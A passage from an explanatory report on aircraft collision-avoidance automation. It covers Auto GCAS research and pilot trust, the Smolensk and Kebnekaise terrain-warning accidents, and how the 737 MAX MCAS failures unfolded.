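*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) defines a nuisance-free recovery by two conditions, which together are stricter than late timing alone. The aircraft must just touch the safety buffer at its closest point to the ground, because a recovery that stays higher began too soon. Until that point, at least one control command must also be at its permitted limit. If the software pulls gently, the pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder, and will probably regard the intervention as unnecessary.

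Their design does not predict a complete recovery path. It uses a barrier function, a quantity *b* that stays positive while the aircraft is safe, such as its height above the buffer. In a simplified case where the controls act directly on vertical acceleration, the software checks at every instant that

*b*″ + *k*₁*b*′ + *k*₀*b* ≥ 0,

where *b*′ is the rate at which the height is changing, *b*″ is the vertical acceleration, and *k*₁ and *k*₀ are positive settings. In level flight well above the ground the condition holds and the pilot flies freely. In a dive, *b*′ is negative and *b* is shrinking, so the sum falls towards zero, and the software then adds whatever pull is needed to stop it going below.

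With fixed settings, this would start too early and too gently in some dives. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore vary the constraint with the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed, using values optimised in advance. Other barrier functions keep angle of attack, g and bank within limits during the recovery.

In simulations of an F-16, the method recovered the aircraft from 849 of 850 randomly chosen dives. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 180. Every trial began with a dive, so the results give little evidence about nuisance activations in ordinary flying, which matter more to whether pilots switch the system off. To be 95 per cent confident that nuisance activations occur less than once in 100,000 flying hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours without one. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would take two years to fly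 that many hours, so only a fleet in service could supply the evidence.

### What pilots told the researchers

AFRL, NASA and California State University, Northridge began studying pilots' trust in Auto GCAS before it reached the squadrons. They sent experimental test pilots an online questionnaire, followed up with interviews, and looked for recurring themes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports on 15 pilots interviewed for 20 to 60 minutes each. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) describes what appears to be the same group. The pilots it describes were aged 28 to 65, had all flown with Auto GCAS at least once, and had a median of two and a half years' experience working with it.

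Lyons and colleagues report that avoiding false alarms did the most to win pilots' trust in the system. The pilots also valued the reliability they had seen in testing, the familiar manoeuvre and the chevrons. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they trusted the system before flying it because they respected the engineers, and that they would believe a fellow pilot's recommendation sooner than a manager's.

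But Koltai and colleagues also came across rumours that Auto GCAS didn't work, based on crashes of aircraft that did not have it. A few pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had flown with another system. This is an easy mistake to make after decades of development and several similar acronyms, but it means a pilot could distrust Auto GCAS because of another system's nuisance warnings.

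Eleven of the pilots graphed their trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Most trusted it too little at first and ended up trusting it only slightly less than they thought its capability warranted. The researchers also asked the pilots how much automation they would accept, on a ten-point scale. At level 10, the computer even decides whether to inform the human. Nearly two-thirds chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto GCAS chose the lowest levels.

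Pilots therefore seem to accept the system more as they gain experience with it, but flying experience may not have the same effect. The test pilots thought that younger pilots, who had grown up with computers, would accept Auto GCAS more readily than older pilots used to flying by feel. This was their opinion of other pilots, and neither paper compares novices with veterans directly. A sample of 15 was also too small to separate the effect of a pilot's age from that of years of flying or time spent with Auto GCAS.

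Several of the pilots said that Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues without mentioning any benefit to themselves. Nearly all of them had lost a colleague to controlled flight into terrain, so they knew the danger. Koltai and colleagues connect this attitude to the confidence that fighter pilots need in combat, and warn that it could lead them not to use the system. In the earlier inequality, these pilots accept the average value of *r* but put their own far below it. Fewer nuisance activations would give them less to object to, but would not correct their estimate of their own *r*.

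A pilot can also misuse the system while leaving it on. Three of the 15 said that Auto GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower because of it. The chevrons could encourage this by showing a pilot how close the next recovery is. Pilots from developmental testing, which checks whether a design works, typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those from operational testing, which checks whether a system is useful in service, typically wanted them on. With the chevrons off, a pilot loses the cue that makes a recovery easiest to recognise and a chance to pull up before the software does.

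Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that test pilots who had worked on Auto GCAS were likely to view it favourably, so the researchers turned to ordinary squadrons. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a planned four-year study with a large survey and visits to F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots. Only about 12 per cent, or some 17 pilots, had experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system by its reputation, their training and the fact that it had not activated while they were flying.

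*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in its first year of interviews that F-16 pilots generally received Auto GCAS well and trusted it appropriately. Pilots tended to blame the hardware when something went wrong, and news of lives saved strengthened their trust. Activations did not damage the system's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. They also concluded that the anticipation cue could change how pilots fly on operations, which supports the test pilots' worry about the chevrons.

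This evidence does not show how often pilots switch Auto GCAS off. Lyons and colleagues noted in 2015 that pilots can turn the system on or off in flight, which is why they think trust matters, but they did not count how often pilots do so. The favourable interviews make routine switching off seem unlikely, but they cannot rule out that pilots do it for particular kinds of mission, and pilots may not remember or admit every occasion. Recorded data from the aircraft would settle the question if analysts counted the hours with the system on and off separately for low flying, formation and other tasks.

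### Lives saved

Auto GCAS saved its first pilot in November 2014, two months after the Air Force began fitting it to aircraft. The pilot's aircraft was in a steep strafing attack when the system took over, and the pilot helped by pulling 7 g. A second save followed less than two months later, on a training flight over the Mediterranean.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The count is undated but must be from 2019 or later, because it appears beside news of the technology's move to the F-35 that year. Altunkaya and Özkol cite an earlier total of eight pilots and seven aircraft up to 2019, and a forecast that Auto GCAS would save nine pilots and 11 F-16s over the F-16's remaining life. AFRL's count already matches the forecast for aircraft and exceeds it for pilots.

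Each save proves that the system was on during that flight. Judging how often pilots leave it on in dangerous situations would require comparing the saves with the crashes in which it was off. AFRL's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of controlled flights into terrain likewise applies only when the system is on. Lyons and colleagues describe the figure as the share of past accidents that the system was designed to prevent. For the hypothetical pilot who switches it off when flying low, the protection would be about 20 per cent.

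### Crashes without its protection

Two F-16 pilots died as the Air Force was starting to install Auto GCAS. Matthew LaCourse, a contract pilot and retired lieutenant colonel, became disoriented during an intercept on 6 November 2014 and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. Captain William DuBois hit the ground on 1 December after losing his bearings on approach to a base in the Middle East. The pilot saved over the Mediterranean knew both men and wrote to AFRL that earlier installation of Auto GCAS might have prevented both accidents, which implies that their aircraft did not yet have it. Neither pilot had any part in deciding when to fund and install the system.

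ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, attributes the long delay in fielding Auto GCAS to distrust, which it calls "the killer". Distrust does seem to have been at least partly responsible. Koltai and colleagues heard that some people in the Air Force thought crashes into terrain weeded out weak pilots. They also heard that combat equipment often took priority over safety equipment in funding, so the programme's supporters presented Auto GCAS as both. The early hardware also contributed to the delay because it was too expensive for the fleet.

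Two later accidents involved faulty instruments. On 6 May 2023, an F-16C of Pacific Air Forces entered cloud after take-off and lost part of its electrical power. A U.S. Air Force accident board found that the pilot's instruments then showed a false horizon with no sign of failure, and that the standby instrument gave a different reading from the main one. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected safely at 710 feet above the ground.

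In December 2023, another F-16 crashed off South Korea after the unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* reports that visibility was poor, that the backup attitude indicator also malfunctioned, and that investigators could not determine why the navigation unit failed.

The technical cause is clearest in the December crash. The navigation unit had failed, and Auto GCAS stays inactive after a subsystem failure, so it should have been unavailable whatever the pilot had selected. The cause is less certain in the May accident, because the false horizon appeared with no failure indication. If the same bad data reached Auto GCAS, either its integrity monitors blocked a recovery or the software was using an incorrect attitude.

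In both accidents, the fault that disoriented the pilot could also have disabled Auto GCAS, which is meant to protect disoriented pilots. Leaving it switched on does not prevent this. Engineers could reduce the risk by giving Auto GCAS attitude and position data from a source that doesn't share a power supply or sensor with the pilot's main display. They would still have to decide what the software should do when data from the two sources conflict, since rolling the aircraft to a false horizon near the ground could be worse than doing nothing.

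A fatal crash in Nevada on 4 April 2018 looks like the kind of accident that Auto GCAS should prevent. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a pilot of the Thunderbirds display team flew upside down for about 22 seconds at roughly 5,500 feet above the ground, at up to −2 g, which pushes blood towards the head. He then pulled down into a half-loop and reached more than 8.5 g. The negative g had lowered his tolerance for the positive g that followed, and he lost consciousness. He began to move the controls again about one second before impact, with the nose 57 degrees down.

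The board's executive summary attributes the crash to G-LOC and does not mention Auto GCAS. The accident therefore can't count as evidence that the team had switched the system off for its display routine, even though close formation and steep dives at low height are likely to cause nuisance activations. Nor is it evidence of a technical fault.

### The F-35, the F-22 and the Navy

AFRL always intended Auto GCAS for more than one aircraft. In early 2015 the Air Force expected it on the F-35 around 2024, but it arrived in 2019. FliegerWeb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* reports that installation began with the F-35A, the Air Force's version, seven years earlier than originally planned.

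For the F-22, the programme office kept AFRL's automatic recovery manoeuvres but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude, according to Air Force Magazine. This is simpler, but it brings back the old problem of nuisance recoveries. An altitude high enough to protect a pilot in the mountains will cause unwanted recoveries over low ground, and one low enough for the plains will not stop the aircraft hitting a ridge. Pilots of the two aircraft may therefore have different reasons for switching off similar functions.

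The F-16 system is also being expanded and upgraded, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

The US Navy is the next large user of Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin installing the system on its F/A-18E/F Super Hornet fighters and on the EA-18 Growler, an electronic warfare aircraft based on the Super Hornet. The Navy wants to reduce controlled flight into terrain, as the Air Force did.

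Some of the F-16 work should carry over to other aircraft. Niedober and colleagues found that the 1.5-second criterion applies to any aircraft, because it is measured back from the last moment at which that aircraft could recover. The recovery manoeuvre is harder to transfer because pilots have to find it suitably aggressive for the aircraft they fly. The Navy also has to decide when the system should stay inactive. A nuisance pull-up on approach to a carrier, often at night, would give naval aviators a strong reason to switch the system off.

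## Terrain warnings that did not prevent a crash: Smolensk 2010 and Kebnekaise 2012

Military transports usually have a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) but no automatic recovery. Two such aircraft flew into the ground even though their TAWS was working as designed. In 2010, a Polish crew kept descending despite repeated warnings at Smolensk, Russia. In 2012, a Norwegian crew hit Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, without hearing a warning, because the TAWS mode they had selected had no terrain data for that region.

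### How a TAWS works and why crews turn it down

A TAWS takes the aircraft's position from the navigation system and its height from the pressure altimeter, then checks a stored database for the ground heights along the path ahead. If the aircraft is going to pass too close to the ground, a voice calls "Terrain ahead", and if the danger grows, "Pull up". On the Norwegian C-130J, the first call requires a moderate correction within three to five seconds, and the second requires the hardest possible climb within one or two seconds.

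An older set of warnings uses the downward-looking radio altimeter and needs no database. A fast descent or ground rising quickly beneath the aircraft can trigger them.

The pressure altimeter matters in both accidents. It converts air pressure into height, measured from a reference pressure that the crew set. If they set the pressure at sea level, it shows height above sea level. If they set the pressure at the runway (a setting called QFE), it shows height above the runway and reads zero on landing. Terrain databases list heights above sea level, so a TAWS will misjudge the aircraft's clearance above the terrain if the crew use QFE and the TAWS does not allow for it.

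Military crews have good reasons to want fewer warnings. They deliberately fly low through valleys, where a TAWS with ordinary settings would sound almost continuously. They also land at military airfields that are missing from commercial databases, so a TAWS may warn of a crash during a normal landing. Manufacturers therefore provide modes that check for terrain over a shorter distance ahead, and buttons that inhibit terrain warnings altogether.

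### Smolensk: warnings without a response

On 10 April 2010 a Polish Air Force Tu-154M carrying Poland's president and 95 other people approached the military airfield Smolensk "Severny" in fog. The crew were allowed to descend to 100 metres above the runway, and then had to climb away unless they could see the ground. They kept descending, and the aircraft hit trees about 1,100 metres short of the runway, killing everyone aboard.

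There are two official accounts of the Smolensk crash. The Moscow-based Interstate Aviation Committee, which led the technical investigation, completed its *Final Report* in January 2011. Poland's Committee for Investigation of National Aviation Accidents conducted its own inquiry and also produced a *Final Report*.

The TAWS manufacturer had never included Smolensk "Severny" in its airport database. The aircraft's manual required crews landing at an unlisted airfield to press a button marked TERR INHIBIT, which silenced the forward-looking warnings and kept the older ones. The manual also told crews using QFE to press a second button so that the TAWS would allow for it. But the QFE mode did not work at unlisted airfields and could not be combined with TERR INHIBIT. A crew landing at Smolensk using QFE could therefore follow the manual only by giving up the forward-looking warnings.

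This crew set QFE and did not press TERR INHIBIT. When the first warning sounded, the TAWS recorded a height of about 330 metres, which matches the aircraft's height above the runway. The runway is about 260 metres above sea level, so the TAWS apparently placed the aircraft 260 metres too low.

An aircraft on the correct approach path is 200 metres above the runway when it is four kilometres away. If that figure is treated as a height above sea level, it puts the aircraft 60 metres below the runway, so the TAWS would probably have warned even a crew flying the approach perfectly.

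The Interstate Aviation Committee reconstructed the last minute from the TAWS memory and the flight recorders:

| Local time | Height above runway | Warning | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40:06 | about 330 m | "Terrain ahead", for six seconds | No comment |
| 10:40:12 | about 300 m | Warning stops | Someone resets the commander's altimeter |
| 10:40:32 | 180 m | "Terrain ahead" | None |
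| 10:40:39 | 115 m | "Terrain ahead, pull up"; warnings continue until impact | None |
| 10:40:51 | 10–20 m | Radio altimeter alarm as well | Co-pilot calls "Go around" and pulls slightly |
| 10:40:55 | about 30 m above a valley floor | Warnings continue | Hard pull, probably by the commander |

The crew had enough time to recover, with sixteen seconds between the first "pull up" warning and the hard pull on the controls. In simulator trials, a test pilot who broke off the same steep descent lost 20 to 25 metres before the aircraft began to climb, and an attempt from 20 metres ended in a crash. The investigators concluded that the Tu-154M could have recovered safely from 40 metres if trees and rising ground are ignored.

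The crew misjudged their height, which was part of the problem. The navigator was reading heights from the radio altimeter while the aircraft crossed a valley up to 60 metres below the runway. The ground was falling away beneath them, so he and his colleagues called out "100 metres" three times in eight seconds while the aircraft sank 60 to 70 metres. The commander was probably looking outside for the runway. He had not flown an approach in weather this close to his limits for over five months. He had planned to climb away on autopilot if the approach failed, but the automatic go-around needed a radio landing aid that Smolensk lacked.

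False alarms may also have contributed. The commander had been co-pilot on a flight to the same airfield three days earlier. If that crew used the same settings, they probably heard "Terrain ahead" before landing safely. The crew's silence after the first warning on 10 April could mean that they had learned to expect it or that they were too busy to take it in, and the recordings can't show which.

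#### The altimeter reset

At 10:40:12 someone changed the pressure setting on the commander's main altimeter from 745 to 760 millimetres of mercury, the standard setting crews use at cruising height. This raised its reading by about 165 metres, or 168 according to the Polish committee's *Landing approach profile of Tu-154M aircraft tail number 101*. The warning stopped at the same moment and resumed twenty seconds later.

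The change made the TAWS more accurate, reducing its error from about 260 metres too low to about 95 metres. But it introduced an error in the commander's altimeter, which would have shown about 265 metres when the aircraft reached the 100-metre limit. The co-pilot's altimeter and a smaller mechanical one in front of the commander were still set correctly.

The investigations disagree about why this happened. The Interstate Aviation Committee could not establish who made the change or why. It noted that only the commander or the navigator could reach the control, and thought the navigator had most likely confused it with the QFE button beside the TAWS display. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the Polish report, the co-pilot deliberately raised the reading to "fool the TAWS".

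In both accounts, a crew member was probably trying to silence the TAWS. If the Polish account is right, the crew responded to the first warning by overriding it, and stopped it by changing the height reading it depended on. Unlike using TERR INHIBIT, this also made an instrument the commander needed read wrongly. Both investigations found that nobody responded to the "pull up" warning.

They also differ over the air traffic controllers, who repeatedly told the crew that they were on course and on the glide path while the TAWS was warning them to climb. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Polish committee wrote that these calls might have affirmed the crew's belief that the approach was going well. The committee's list of causes, quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M 101, Saturday 10 April 2010*, includes the controller's late instruction to level out.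 The Interstate Aviation Committee found that the glide path on the controller's screen was half a degree too steep, but that this could not have brought an aircraft down early.

Pressing TERR INHIBIT, as the manual required, might not have saved them. The TAWS also detected an excessive descent rate at 10:40:46, but gave no separate call because "pull up" had priority. With the terrain warnings inhibited, "sink rate" would presumably have been the first TAWS warning the crew heard, seven seconds later than "pull up" and at roughly 60 metres above the runway. But the crew would have had less reason to dismiss it, because it depended on their descent rate and not on whether the airfield was in the TAWS database.

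### Kebnekaise: a mode without terrain data

On 15 March 2012, a Royal Norwegian Air Force C-130J was flying from Evenes in northern Norway to Kiruna in Sweden. It was flying level in cloud when it hit the west side of Kebnekaise at 2,014 metres, killing all five people aboard. It would have cleared the terrain if it had been about 50 metres higher.

The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, SHK, found no technical fault. Its report, *Accident involving a Royal Norwegian Air Force aircraft of type C-130* (2013), attributes the accident mainly to the crew not noticing the dangers in the clearances they received. Swedish controllers, who had no radar contact with the aircraft, cleared it down to flight level 70, nominally 7,000 feet. Low air pressure that day put flight level 70 at only about 6,600 feet, below the summit. The lowest usable level on the route was flight level 100. TAWS was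 the last protection left after planning and air traffic control had failed.

In Normal mode, the C-130J's TAWS gives about 40 to 60 seconds' warning. Tactical mode, for intentional low flying, looks about half as far ahead and uses a much more detailed terrain database. But that database stops at 60 degrees north, just outside Oslo, and so excludes most of Norway. Farther north, the TAWS in Tactical mode effectively treats the ground as flat. It can still warn of masts and towers, which are in a separate worldwide database, but there were none on the mountain.

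SHK compared what the crew would have received on the accident route:

| Mode | Terrain data at Kebnekaise | Terrain warning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Points 500 or 1,000 m apart | Up to 60 seconds ahead, before the aircraft levelled off |
| Tactical, if the database had covered the area | Points 30 or 100 m apart | About 30 seconds ahead |
| Tactical, as flown | None | None |

The downward-looking warnings could not help either. The crew had set them to trigger at 200 feet above the ground, but the aircraft was flying along a valley, and the ground did not rise that close to it until the last instant. The crew would have needed a setting of at least 1,500 feet for a useful warning.

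#### What the crew knew

The crew selected Tactical, a mode for low flying, about an hour before the crash, while circling and waiting to go to Kiruna. Selecting it was an item on their Combat Entry Checklist. Seventeen seconds later the co-pilot remarked that there would be no low flying on this trip, and the commander agreed.

When the crew selected it, two tones sounded and the message TAWS TACTICAL VOID appeared. The commander read it out. Twenty-five minutes later a loadmaster asked about the display, and the commander said it wasn't working properly "because we are so high". If he meant altitude, he was wrong, since only latitude matters. He may have meant that they were far north, and interviewees told SHK that he had learned about the 60-degree limit in training. But the investigators found no reason why a crew who understood the limit would want to fly without terrain warnings on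 this flight.

Crews were likely to misunderstand the message. It had the lowest priority of any alert on the aircraft, and the emergency checklist listed "None" under "Crew action". It also appeared harmlessly for 10 to 15 seconds whenever Tactical mode was loading. The checklist did state that no alerts would follow while the conditions that triggered the message lasted, but a supplement to the flight manual used the weaker wording "may not give proper terrain warning".

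The worst fault was that the message could disappear while the danger remained. If the aircraft flew into an area with a mast in the obstacle database, the TAWS registered that it had data, and the message disappeared without a sound. The terrain display then showed the ground in black, which according to the flight manual meant more than 2,000 feet of clearance. SHK called this an unsafe condition. It was probably not decisive at Kebnekaise, because later flights showed that the message would have been on as the aircraft approached the mountain. But several pilots in the squadron had seen the message come and go without knowing why, and regarded it as unreliable.

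The crew had trained in Arkansas, well south of the limit. A computer lesson of about 60 pages mentioned the limit as a key point, but none of the questions at the end tested it. Pilots also told SHK that their instructors had taught them, without much explanation, to select TERRAIN INHIBIT together with Tactical, which would remove terrain warnings anywhere. SHK found no sign that this crew had done so.

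Nuisance warnings may have contributed here too. All four Norwegian C-130Js had produced false alerts, nearly always in Normal mode, and the aircraft that crashed had produced the most. This would give crews a reason to prefer Tactical mode, though SHK does not list it among the likely explanations. SHK gives more weight to a checklist habit carried over from training, the lack of a rule about when to use Tactical, and poor understanding of the system.

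#### Recommendations and changes

SHK recommended that the Norwegian Air Force make sure its crews have the knowledge and routines to use the ground collision warnings safely. It also asked for procedures to stop aircraft descending below the minimum safe altitude on instrument flights.

By then the Air Force had restricted Tactical mode to low-level flying in visual conditions. Lockheed Martin, which makes the C-130J, had banned the mode's use beyond the database's limits. It had also replaced "None" in the checklist with instructions to keep a safe altitude or sight of the ground, and to select Normal if alerts are required. SHK judged that the manufacturer's changes dealt with the faults it had found. They still depend on the crew reading the message and acting on it, which would be unnecessary if the system returned to Normal automatically when the data ran out.

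### Ignoring a warning and not having one

Both crews overrode their terrain warnings, but only the Polish crew could have known at the time that they were doing so. They heard "pull up" and kept descending. The Norwegian crew disabled their forward-looking terrain warnings while working through a checklist, and probably did not realise how much warning they had lost.

The two crashes therefore call for different remedies. A crew who hear warnings and continue need warnings they have reason to believe, and training to climb at "pull up" before working out whether the warning is correct. An automatic recovery would remove the need for them to respond. None of this would have helped at Kebnekaise, because no warning sounded and an automatic recovery that relied on the same empty database would also have stayed inactive.

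Silence is also harder to interpret than a warning. A TAWS is silent both when there is no dangerous terrain nearby and when it has no terrain data, so a crew cannot tell from an uneventful flight whether it is protecting them. Every safe trip north of 60 degrees in Tactical mode could have strengthened the Norwegian pilots' confidence in protection they did not have. Of the six assumptions, recognition failed at Kebnekaise because the only sign of the problem was a low-priority message that several pilots could not interpret.

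### Tests that would have revealed the weaknesses

Testers could have found the Kebnekaise weakness without a flight by comparing the database's limits with a map of Norway. Before delivery, the US and Norwegian air forces tested the warnings on the aircraft that later crashed and spot-checked the databases, but only north of Atlanta.

A flight test would have quickly confirmed this. After the accident, SHK had a Norwegian C-130J fly the same route 14 times in good visibility, seven times in each mode, and pull up one nautical mile, about 13 seconds at the speed flown, before the point of impact. The crew got early and very clear warnings in normal mode, but no meaningful warnings before the pull-up in tactical mode.

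To find the vanishing message as well, testers would have had to fly in Tactical mode, north of the limit, from an area without masts into one with them. They were unlikely to try this by chance, but could have arrived at it by listing every combination of mode, terrain data and obstacle data and checking what the crew would see and hear in each. They should then have asked pilots who had not been briefed what protection they thought they had. Some would probably have answered wrongly, given how the squadron's pilots described the message afterwards.

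A database can also contain errors in the areas it covers. After an incident during military low-level flying, SHK's *RM 2015 02 Summary and recommendations* (2015) reported that Sweden's obstacle database gave the wrong position or height for some obstacles and omitted others. A tester can check for such errors by comparing a sample of real masts and hills with their database entries, particularly near the bases where the aircraft will fly low.

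Tests for the Smolensk weakness would have to cover the crew as well as the equipment. Testers would first fly correct approaches to an airfield missing from the database, using both altimeter settings, with TERR INHIBIT on and off. If the TAWS called "Terrain ahead" on these approaches, crews at such airfields would routinely hear it. Testers would then reset the altimeter during a warning to show that a crew could silence the TAWS by making their own height reading wrong.

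The testers would then need to measure how routine false alarms affect a crew's reactions, which is safer in a simulator. One group of crews would make several normal landings at the unlisted airfield with the warnings sounding each time, and another group would make the same landings without them. Both groups would then fly too low on an approach in fog, and the testers would time how long each crew took to climb after the "pull up" warning. A test that used only crews who had never heard a false alarm could pass a system that crews ignore after repeated false alarms.

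## MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX and the KC-46 tanker: overriding a function that is hard to recognise

The Boeing 737 MAX is a civil airliner, but the investigations of its two crashes are the fullest public record of a manufacturer wrongly relying on pilots to override a function. They matter to the US Air Force because its KC-46 tanker has a related function, also called MCAS.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down on two 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019 because of false data from one sensor, and 346 people died. The crews had many warnings at once, but none indicated that MCAS was the cause, whereas the Norwegian crew at Kebnekaise heard no warning.

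### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous 737 and sit higher and farther forward. In a few situations, such as the approach to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing added MCAS to restore the required feel. Airliners don't normally fly in these conditions, so Boeing expected most crews would never encounter MCAS.

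MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose from moment to moment with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser that follows the control column. The whole stabiliser also tilts, more slowly, so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column, which is called trimming. Pilots usually trim with thumb switches that run an electric motor, but they can turn a wheel by hand. If the stabiliser is far out of trim, they have to pull hard just to fly level, and eventually the elevator can't compensate.

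The original version worked as follows:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, a flight control computer read the angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had two sensors and two computers, but the computers took turns from flight to flight and each used only the sensor on its own side.
2. If the angle was above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down. At low speed it could move it by 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
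3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. If a pilot used the thumb switches, MCAS stopped. If the angle still read high five seconds after the pilot released them, it started again.

With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the last step could repeat indefinitely. Each activation started from the stabiliser's current position, so if a pilot only partly corrected one activation, the next began with the aircraft already trimmed nose-down. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT (2019), notes in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the first crash that two uncorrected activations of 2.5 degrees each were enough to reach the stabiliser's nose-down limit.

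The thumb switches could therefore only interrupt MCAS. To switch it off, the crew had to use two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the electric trim motor. But this also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to trim with the hand wheel.

Boeing had also disabled a more instinctive override. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops any electric nose-down trim. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling towards a stall, so Boeing turned this protection off whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back still moved the elevator, but MCAS kept trimming the stabiliser nose-down.

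### What the crews knew

Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS. According to KNKT, Boeing proposed in 2016 to leave it out, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background without crew input, and that pilots could handle a failure with an existing procedure.

This was the runaway stabiliser procedure, which is used when the stabiliser moves without a command. The crew hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set both cutout switches and trim by hand. Boeing expected pilots to know the procedure from memory, but the training for pilots moving to the 737 MAX did not review it.

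Ethiopian Airlines' pilots had more information than Lion Air's. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim. In it, the FAA told crews to set the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines recorded that it had revised the flight manual to comply. But the captain of the Ethiopian flight that crashed had taken his last simulator check on 1 October 2018, so that check could not have covered the new instructions.

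### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

The first aircraft's problem began when Lion Air's maintenance contractor replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October 2018 with one that read about 21 degrees too high. A workshop had probably calibrated the replacement wrongly.

On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times in three minutes and 40 seconds before the crew used the cutout switches. When the captain moved the switches back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut out the trim again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

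This crew had some advantages. The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with an engineer before the flight, and he asked off-duty pilots travelling on the aircraft to help in the cockpit. His report after the flight did not mention the cutout switches, the stall warning or the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The airline's duty pilot thought the problem was a routine fault, and the aircraft flew again the next morning as Lion Air 610.

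As the aircraft took off, the captain's stick shaker began to vibrate his control column, which normally warns of an approaching stall. The left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes, triggering the alerts IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE. A light also warned of a pressure difference in the system that gives the column its feel. The one bad sensor caused all of this, but the crew had no direct sign of that. An AOA DISAGREE alert should have shown that the angle-of-attack sensors differed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display.

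MCAS also didn't behave like the fault that pilots had learned to expect. In a typical runaway, the stabiliser keeps moving, but with MCAS it stopped by itself, or when a pilot used the thumb switches, and then stayed still for five seconds. KNKT adds that the stick shaker may have drowned out the noise of the trim wheel, which turns whenever the stabiliser moves.

The crew disabled MCAS for a while, probably without realising it, by extending the flaps again, because MCAS worked only with the flaps up. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the flaps were out for almost two minutes after the second activation. The crew then retracted them, and MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. A crew who knew how MCAS worked would have had a good reason to leave the flaps out.

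The captain countered most of the activations with long presses of the thumb switches. He then gave control to the first officer, who had been looking for a checklist, and did not tell him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer's trim inputs were too short, and the pull needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for brief two-handed use. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

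### Ethiopian Airlines 302: after the cutout switches

On 10 March 2019 a crew in Ethiopia used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, but still crashed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the sequence below. A lower stabiliser number means more nose-down trim. The aircraft had taken off at 5.6 units.

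| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser, units |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor reading jumps after take-off; stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, lasting 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation; captain then trims nose-up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew use the cutout switches | 2.3 |
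| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement; stabiliser stays still | 2.3 |
| 05:41:56 | First officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working | About 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Crew restore electric trim and make two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, lasting 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | |

The cutout switches worked, since the stabiliser did not move when MCAS commanded it at 05:40:43. But they left the stabiliser where it was, with much more nose-down trim than before MCAS first activated. For the next two and a half minutes the crew had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds. The aircraft climbed when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did.

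The hand wheel was supposed to let them correct this. It gets harder to turn as the air pushes harder on the stabiliser, and that load grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. The right-hand airspeed rose from 267 knots around the first activation to 367 knots when the crew restored electric trim. The air pressure behind the load therefore nearly doubled:

(367 / 267)² ≈ 1.9.

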